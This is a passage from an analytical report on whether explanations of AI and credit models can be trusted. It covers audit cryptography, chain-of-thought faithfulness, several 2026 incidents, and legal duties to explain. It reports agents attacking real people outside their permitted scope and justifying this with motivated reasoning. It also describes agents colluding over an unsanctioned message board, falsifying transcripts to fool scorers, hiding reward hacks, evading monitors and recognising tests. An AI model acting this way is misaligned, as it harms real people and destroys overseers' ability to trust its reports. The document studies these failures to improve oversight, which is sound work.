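Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that makes small deceptions less reliable:

1. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, such as 2,000 applicants.
2. The provider records its model's decision on every candidate and sends the auditor a short digital fingerprint of the results, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor chooses 400 candidates at random and retrieves only those decisions, without revealing which ones.

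The last step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a one in the position of the wanted answer and zeros everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table of answers by the encrypted list and returns the result, which only the auditor can decrypt. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, a lookup in a one-gigabyte database took about a tenth of a second. The provider doesn't need to modify its model, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 questions.

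The provider now has to change answers without knowing which ones count. In the example, bringing the gap among all 2,000 candidates down to five points takes ten changes, or 0.5% of the answers. That is the same share as two in 400, so 50 check queries would still detect the changes only 22% of the time. But the provider could no longer rely on passing. If it approves about half of all applicants, the gap in a random sample of 400 has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the lender would still fail roughly half the time.

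To pass more reliably, the provider needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability 1 − δ if it reduces the gap among all the candidates to the limit minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

where *n*_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. For a 95% chance in the example, this margin is 21 points. The limit is only five, so the target is impossible and the most the provider can do is erase the gap entirely. That takes 60 changes, or 3% of the candidates, which 50 check queries would catch 78% of the time.

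The formula gives a sufficient number of changes, but a provider might need fewer. This affects the paper's main experimental result. Godinot and colleagues simulated providers that wanted to hide half their gap, in seven comparisons with 80% effective check queries. Hiding the questions roughly doubled the detection rate in most of them. With 50 check queries, the rate rose from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS, and from 20% to 36% for gender in credit-card data. But in all seven comparisons, the margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the simulated provider erased its whole gap instead of half. A provider willing to risk failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

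Sampling error can also make honest providers fail an audit. A lender with no gap would fail the five-point limit in about 26% of audits with 400 questions, but only about 1% of audits with 2,000 questions drawn from 10,000 candidates. Detection is also unreliable when one group is small. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller language group made up 8% of the candidates, 50 check queries detected manipulation less than 3% of the time, even with hidden questions.

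The provider still knows it is in an audit and sees every candidate. If it uses a fairer model for the whole set, only the check queries can reveal this, and the provider may recognise some of them. The candidates must also resemble the people the model is used on in practice, so the protocol is better suited to counting decisions than to computing attributions. The protocol hides which candidates the auditor uses but not what they look like, so an explainer's artificial applicants would stand out among real ones.

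Godinot and colleagues consider running the provider's model on encrypted questions, which would remove the need for a shared list. This would hide the artificial inputs too, but it takes far more computing power and often requires changes to the model.

### Proving that an explanation came from a particular model

Cryptography can also prevent a provider from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard tools, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment is a short string that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret data used in it.

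The provider publishes a commitment to its model and to the explainer's settings. When a customer submits an application, the provider returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the application, so the provider could still cheat by trying many sets of copies and keeping the one that gives the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, the provider commits to one random number in advance and the customer supplies another, and the two together determine the copies.

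Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so the proof takes shortcuts. For example, it checks that the provider's weights are close enough to the best possible ones instead of repeating the search for them. In the experiments with neural networks, the provider took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer took about 0.12 seconds to check it.

The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models combined five or six decision trees. Rounding the networks' numbers to suit the proof software reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point. The results show that the approach is practical for a small credit model, but they give little indication of the resources a large one would need.

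Yadav and colleagues also tried a variant for applicants far from the boundary between approval and refusal. All of LIME's altered copies of such an applicant may get the same decision, so LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. The variant looks for the nearest point with a different decision and explains the model there. Its explanations were at least as faithful as ordinary LIME's, but a proof took nearly five minutes.

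A valid proof shows only that the provider ran the agreed calculation on the committed model. It does not show that LIME measures what the customer wants to know, or that the experiments' 300 copies per explanation were enough for a stable ranking.

The proof also does not rule out the alterations that misled explainers in 2019. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could train a biased model to have innocuous explanations, commit to it and produce valid proofs for every customer. They suggest also requiring proof that the provider trained the model in an agreed way. That could expose a training procedure designed to mislead, but it would not show how many honestly trained models the provider discarded before committing to one.

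Proofs and behavioural tests can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Carmichael and Scheirer's test needs nothing from the provider except access to the model, but a provider can defeat it by using a fairer model during the audit. If the provider must commit to a model beforehand, and customers can check their own decisions against the same commitment, the auditor tests the same model that makes customers' decisions. The provider would then have to hide any deception in behaviour of that model that the auditor's queries miss.

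## Explanations in safety reviews of frontier models

Cryptographic proofs of explanations have so far worked only for very small models, so reviewers of frontier models have to rely on the model's written reasoning, a few readings of its internals and the developer's own account of its tests. Several serious incidents in 2026 let outside reviewers check how reliable that evidence is.

### Whether reasoning mentions what changed the answer

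A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Reviewers can't observe this directly, but they can plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
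3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, did so 39% of the time. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The study corrects for answers that switch by chance. Suppose each question has four options, and 100 answers move to the hinted option while 20 move to one of the other two. If chance moves are spread evenly, about ten of the 100 were due to chance. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 25 cases, the corrected rate is 25 out of 90, or 28%.

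Anthropic's researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them score highly without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but on most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A reviewer usually has to infer what did not matter from what the chain of thought leaves out. Suppose a hint sways 20 answers in 100, and it appears in the reasoning for five of those and none of the others. Of the 95 answers whose reasoning omits the hint, it still swayed 15, or 16%. Finding no mention of the hint therefore lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance that it swayed an answer only from 20% to 16%.

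These rates come from short questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down. On a long task, the model may need written notes to finish, so more of its real reasoning could appear in them. The 2026 reviews cover newer models on long tasks but did not repeat the hint experiment.

### Attacks that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had internet access and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created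 fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. A reviewer who took this at face value would conclude that the model had the facts wrong and that better information would have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that conclusion by changing the information the model had. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced its history with a summary, as agents often do when their history gets too long. They then added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. In some trials, the model continued the task while another program simulated the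 internet. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples (95% confidence interval, about 3% to 31%).

The model's stated view of the targets therefore probably had little to do with whether it attacked, since the edits changed one and not the other. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this was motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often models gave them. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for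 an AI coding tool, though a human programmer might also have such a file. Every invalid justification they saw favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes would probably have sometimes favoured the opposite view.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

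Depending on the model, models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in their chain of thought in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. In the other runs, the model may have failed to consider the harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. These possibilities would call for different remedies, but the count doesn't show which one occurred.

The targets in the rerun really were simulated, though, so a model that said so was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation isn't real, because some models also say this in ordinary use. Invalid reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not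 have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

### Models that recognise a test

Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked in the rerun. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, makes good results hard to interpret because the model may behave differently when it sees no sign of a test.

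Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to whether a model has recognised its user. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this was no longer visible in newer models. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for signs of recognition might therefore wrongly conclude that newer models no longer recognise users.

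A developer can look for this awareness inside the model instead. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes such a test from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. The model took the misaligned action in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but wrote in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then found directions in its internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, and steered the model away from them. With some directions, this raised the rate of misaligned action to as much as 8% or 9%, although most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

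The random directions serve as a control, like the random networks used to check probes, which makes this better evidence than an internal reading alone. The original result, 0 of 100, has a 95% interval from 0% to about 4%, but that interval applies to scenarios the model could often recognise as tests. The steered rate measures a different quantity, and it may not match the rate in ordinary use either, because steering can change more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Repeat analyses might also find different directions, just as they find different circuits. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%.

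OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### A risk report and its reviewers

A system card mostly reports test results, while a risk report uses such results to argue that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks its argument about misalignment into claims and grades them in words. One claim is that the company's models don't have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that nobody has noticed. The grades for its supporting grounds are as follows:

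| Grounds | How likely is unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
| Overall | Very unlikely |

Several weak grounds can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, could weaken more than one of these grounds. If earlier models also recognised when they were being tested, Anthropic's good experience with those models is less reassuring too.

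How much a pass should reassure a reviewer depends on the assessment's detection rate, the share of misaligned models it catches. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and the assessment clears 95% of well-aligned models. If it also clears 20% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 2%. If misaligned models recognise the tests and 90% of them pass, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%. The word "unlikely" could describe either result, so readers need an estimate of the detection rate, with an interval.

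The report also discloses a reason to give written reasoning less weight. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report describes how training exposed the chain of thought to pressure from graders "quite a lot". If a grader rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to produce it regardless of what it then does. The exposure doesn't prove that this happened, but reviewers can no longer assume that the reasoning developed without such pressure.

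In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Three reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

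A "low" rating that depends on limited capability may not apply to the next model, even if its test results look the same. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without running the models or interviewing staff. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

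On the risk from AI that automates AI research, METR has also accepted a developer's conclusion while questioning the case for it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" risk rating. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

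### Altered transcripts in the Hugging Face attack

Reviewers of written reasoning usually assume that the rest of the transcript records what the agent did. An attack in July 2026 showed that this assumption is not always safe. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack.

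METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

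Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and looked for ways to cheat. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, so some of them developed ways to make the transcript show a different action from the one they had taken. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer. METR found clear evidence of these alterations in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of the alterations were small, easily spotted tests, such as a command that returned a different word from the one it should have.

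The usual formula would give a 95% interval of about 6% to 9% around that figure, but the interval would be of little use because the transcripts covered nearly all the agents on the message board, leaving little sampling error to measure. The larger error comes from missed cases. METR thinks the true share was higher because its classifier missed several, including one by the agent that founded the board. If the classifier found only half the altered transcripts, the true share would be about 15%.

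An investigator could estimate the number of missed cases by carefully reading a random sample of the transcripts the classifier had passed. If 100 of them contained no alterations, the investigator could be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the remaining 1,200, or 36 transcripts, did. The estimate would cover only alterations that a careful reader could recognise. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

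The agents were more candid in their chain of thought than in the record of actions. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and often acknowledged in it that the attack was out of scope. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its monitor for written reasoning was not running at the time, and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This suggests that monitoring reasoning can be valuable even if many chains of thought are incomplete. But the monitor would have worked because these agents did not try to hide their plans in their reasoning, and the Mythos 5 case shows that reasoning can also make an attack look acceptable.

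Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so METR had to give much of the analysis to other AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack used. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had deceptively submitted malicious code. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

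The analysis agents were in effect explainers with an unknown error rate. METR could measure that rate in future by giving them some transcripts experts have already read in full, including a few with planted alterations. Its investigators did check some of the evidence in a similar way, by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded from this that their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of that size can't show much more, because even if all 100 messages had a match, the 95% interval would start at about 96%.

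The investigators could not test an explanation by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The day before agreeing the investigation's terms with OpenAI, METR had published a list of what such investigations need. According to The Decoder, the list includes the ability to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour, as well as complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Reproducing the behaviour matters most for judging explanations, because AISI could separate Mythos 5's statements from its actions only by running the model again.

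### Why incidents do not give a rate

One well-documented attack refutes a claim that a model never attacks real people, but estimating how often it does so requires counting the occasions when it could have. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. That interval applies to repeated attempts at that one challenge, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. It provides very little evidence about how the model would behave when a customer uses it to fix a website.

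A much larger search does not necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe.

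Four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in about 120 million, is not a meaningful rate because the collection included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and in most of the transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. All four incidents happened in tests from a single partner, where Claude had been told that it was offline but had internet access by mistake. A useful rate would count only situations like those and would need an estimate of how many incidents the two stages of the search missed. It is reassuring that the search found the four known incidents again, but four is too few to estimate a detection rate with any precision.

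Known incidents are also a biased sample of failures, because investigators are more likely to find an attack that triggers an alarm or leaves obvious traces than one that comes with a plausible justification. Explanations drawn from known incidents may therefore make models look more transparent than they are.

### Transparency and confidentiality

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues that the public needs to see much more of this evidence. She thinks developers' safety claims are still too general to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra expects publication to help companies learn safety methods from one another and to let outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress, help set standards. It would also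 expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, because readers could compare the evidence with the evaluators' conclusions.

Developers have reasons to keep some evidence confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This protects its commercial position, but people who want AI development to slow down might accept the reason too. The redactions have a considerable drawback, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

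OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face report were narrower. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. A paraphrase is weaker evidence because readers have to trust that it preserves the meaning. Cotra acknowledges that full transparency isn't achievable, and her team did not publish its prompts or code.

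Outside reviewers' access is improving. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over what they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed such an arrangement in September and said the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

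Some critics doubt that this will keep evaluators independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a badge come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. METR itself says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting the Hugging Face report, although it stands by the report's conclusions.

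METR partly addresses this by stating at the top of each report whether the developer removed anything important. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers of the October assessment can see from its statement that most of the key evidence is missing, and can give the conclusions less weight. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that it found hard to interpret.

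## What laws and supervisors require of explanations

European and US law give some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and bank supervisors expect lenders to understand their models. None of the main rules sets a minimum fidelity, limits how much an explanation may change when someone repeats the analysis, or requires a confidence interval. Several require explanations to be accurate but let a court or supervisor decide what "accurate" means.

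The rules serve two kinds of reader, and an explanation that suits one may be useless to the other. A refused applicant needs a short, true account of one decision, while a supervisor needs evidence of how the model treats all applicants, in enough detail for an expert to test it.

### The right to an explanation under EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this amounts to a right to an explanation, which lawyers had disputed for years.

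A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this account was false, since the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

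The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This requires the explanation to be accurate but sets no numerical threshold. A lender that explained its decisions using a surrogate model that matched 95% of them would probably breach this requirement for one applicant in twenty, because the surrogate would be explaining a decision the lender's model did not make. The surrogate could also give the other applicants wrong reasons, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways.

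A mathematical formula would not satisfy the Court either, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. An authority can check this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, by changing the data and running the model again. SHAP values are a poor substitute, because they can be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model responds to a change.

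An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive much more: her data, the formula, her points for each factor, the ranges of values that earned the same points, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the formula reproduced other people's scores. The Court did not require all this. But if a company says that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

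The expert's list would be far more useful to a supervisor than to most customers, and a supervisor could obtain it through this procedure. The judgment does not specify how an authority should test the explanation, including how many other cases it should check.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The accuracy requirement applies to the system's output, not to the explanation. A provider could report that a credit model predicts 94% of defaults correctly and include a LIME tool without measuring how often the tool's feature rankings change.

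Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a human makes the final decision. The Act does not define "clear and meaningful" or provide a way to measure it.

Most of the rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 July, moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among these uses. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. Those standards could still include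 measurable requirements for explanations, although Article 13 does not require any.

Article 86's start date is less clear. The July regulation did not amend it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

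Even then, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender could keep an existing credit model outside the Act for years by leaving its design unchanged, but the GDPR would still require it to explain fully automated decisions to applicants.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

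US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before modern AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an adverse-action notice to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

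The commentary accepts at least two ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average just above the pass mark |
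|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Debt | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| Open accounts | 10 | 22 | 28 |

A lender that gave two reasons would name income and open accounts under the first method, and open accounts and debt under the second. An analyst using SHAP faces the same choice of reference data. When a score is a simple sum of points, the applicant's shortfall on each factor equals the size of that factor's Shapley value, measured against the chosen group.

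The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. This is close to a test of agreement between explainers, but it has no numerical threshold. The rule also does not require a lender to check whether its reasons would stay the same if the explainer were rerun or the model retrained, either of which can reorder them.

### What supervisors ask for

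From 2011, US supervisors assessed banks' models against guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* to replace it. The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as a possible way to check that a model's design is sound when a review of its theory is impractical. Comparing the model with other models is another option, so a bank could follow the guidance without producing any explanations.

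The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for those systems. The exclusion does not affect Regulation B, so a bank that used a language model to refuse loans would still have to give applicants specific reasons.

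The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other regulators, also withdrew its older handbook on model risk, as its *Model Risk Management* (2026) records. That handbook had dealt with explanations more directly. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, but had not yet done so in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

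EU supervisors are gaining stronger powers over some AI companies. Under the July regulation, the European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include a developer's coding agent. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms. The Office can order these companies to explain their systems and provide access to them, and it can inspect their premises and appoint independent experts. National supervisors generally still oversee the credit models that banks use.

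Companies that give the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risk a fine. The words "incomplete" and "misleading" could matter more than "incorrect", because fairwashing doesn't require false numbers. It is unclear whether choosing a convenient reference group or failing to disclose a search through many models would count as an offence, and this may depend on exactly what the AI Office asked for.

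In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance from five countries and found that few documents mentioned explainability explicitly. The strictest rule was in the United Arab Emirates, where a bank may not treat an outside supplier's model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands the model. Many firms would struggle to comply with such a rule. In the Bank of England's survey, half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

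Their own proposal is more flexible. Supervisors would expect better explanations for riskier uses, and might ask for several methods, since one may not be informative enough. A firm could use a complex model that fell slightly short of the standard if it performed clearly better than simpler ones and the firm added safeguards, such as human oversight and frequent repeat testing. But the repeat tests would check whether the model's outputs stayed consistent, so a model could pass them even if its explanations changed with every run.

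The paper also quotes an example from insurance supervisors, in which a customer learns that a premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on the type of vehicle and 20% on location. The customer probably does not need a margin of error for each figure, but a supervisor needs the margins, the reference group and the method, because a different reasonable choice of group or method might have ranked location first.

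The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explicitly calls for accurate explanations, but only in voluntary guidance. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect the system's reasons or process, and treats this as separate from whether the system's decision was right. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends reporting uncertainty when measuring a system's performance, and explaining and validating the model. Neither document sets a threshold for an explanation's accuracy or stability.

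### When the provider's interests conflict with the reader's

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, doubt that explanations such as SHAP and LIME can do what these laws expect of them. They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that makes a skin cancer diagnosis tool wants doctors to understand it, so it has good reason to choose the most informative explanation. The setting is adversarial when a bank has refused a loan, because the bank would rather give the applicant an explanation that is hard to challenge.

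They argue that the duty to explain is meant to build trust and to help people contest a decision or get a better one, and that an explanation can do this only if it is true. But a complex model usually has no single true reason for a decision, and explainers often give conflicting reasons for the same decision.

The bank can therefore influence the explanation without lying, by choosing the explainer, settings, reference data and model. An outside examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to check more than that would learn more by testing the decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion should require models that people can understand without a separate explainer.

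The argument is convincing for attributions, and the evidence since 2022 has mostly strengthened it. It is weaker for counterfactuals, because a claim that the bank would have approved the loan at a higher income is either true or false of the model. The bank can still choose which true counterfactual to give. Suppose it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €10,000 more, or if they had lived in another postcode. It will probably mention income. That may help the applicant to apply again, but it doesn't reveal possible discrimination by postcode, which a supervisor would have to test for separately.

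There is still a good case for keeping the duty to explain. CK's lawyers could challenge Dun & Bradstreet's explanation because the company had to give one and it did not fit the refusal. An explanation can also reveal a simple mistake in a person's data that only that person may be able to recognise. And it puts the company's account on record, so a supervisor can compare it with the model or with what the company told other customers.

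Bordt and colleagues point out that people have more reason to be truthful when they expect to deal with each other again. A refused applicant may never return, so the bank has little to lose by giving a poor explanation, but it deals with its supervisor for years. If supervisors regularly tested a sample of refusal letters against the model, a misleading letter would be riskier for the bank, even if the applicant could not tell that it was misleading.

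Requiring simpler models would not remove the need for such checks. The expert's list in CK's case suggests that her score came from a formula with points for each factor, which a specialist could have read without SHAP or LIME. Yet an Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in 2025.

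## Statistical standards for explanations offered as evidence of safety

A supervisor adding a numerical standard to these rules would first have to decide who must prove what. Suppose a lender says that postcode has no real influence on its credit scores, which run from 0 to 1, and reports an average attribution for postcode of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01. The attribution is one standard error from zero, so an ordinary significance test would not detect an influence.

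The non-significant result is weak support for the lender's claim, because a test on too few cases would find no significant effect even if postcode mattered. With a standard error of 0.05, an attribution of 0.08 would not be significant either. If a non-significant result counted as evidence of safety, providers could pass more easily by collecting less data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns of the same mistake in claims that a cheaper method works as well as an expensive one.

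### Equivalence tests

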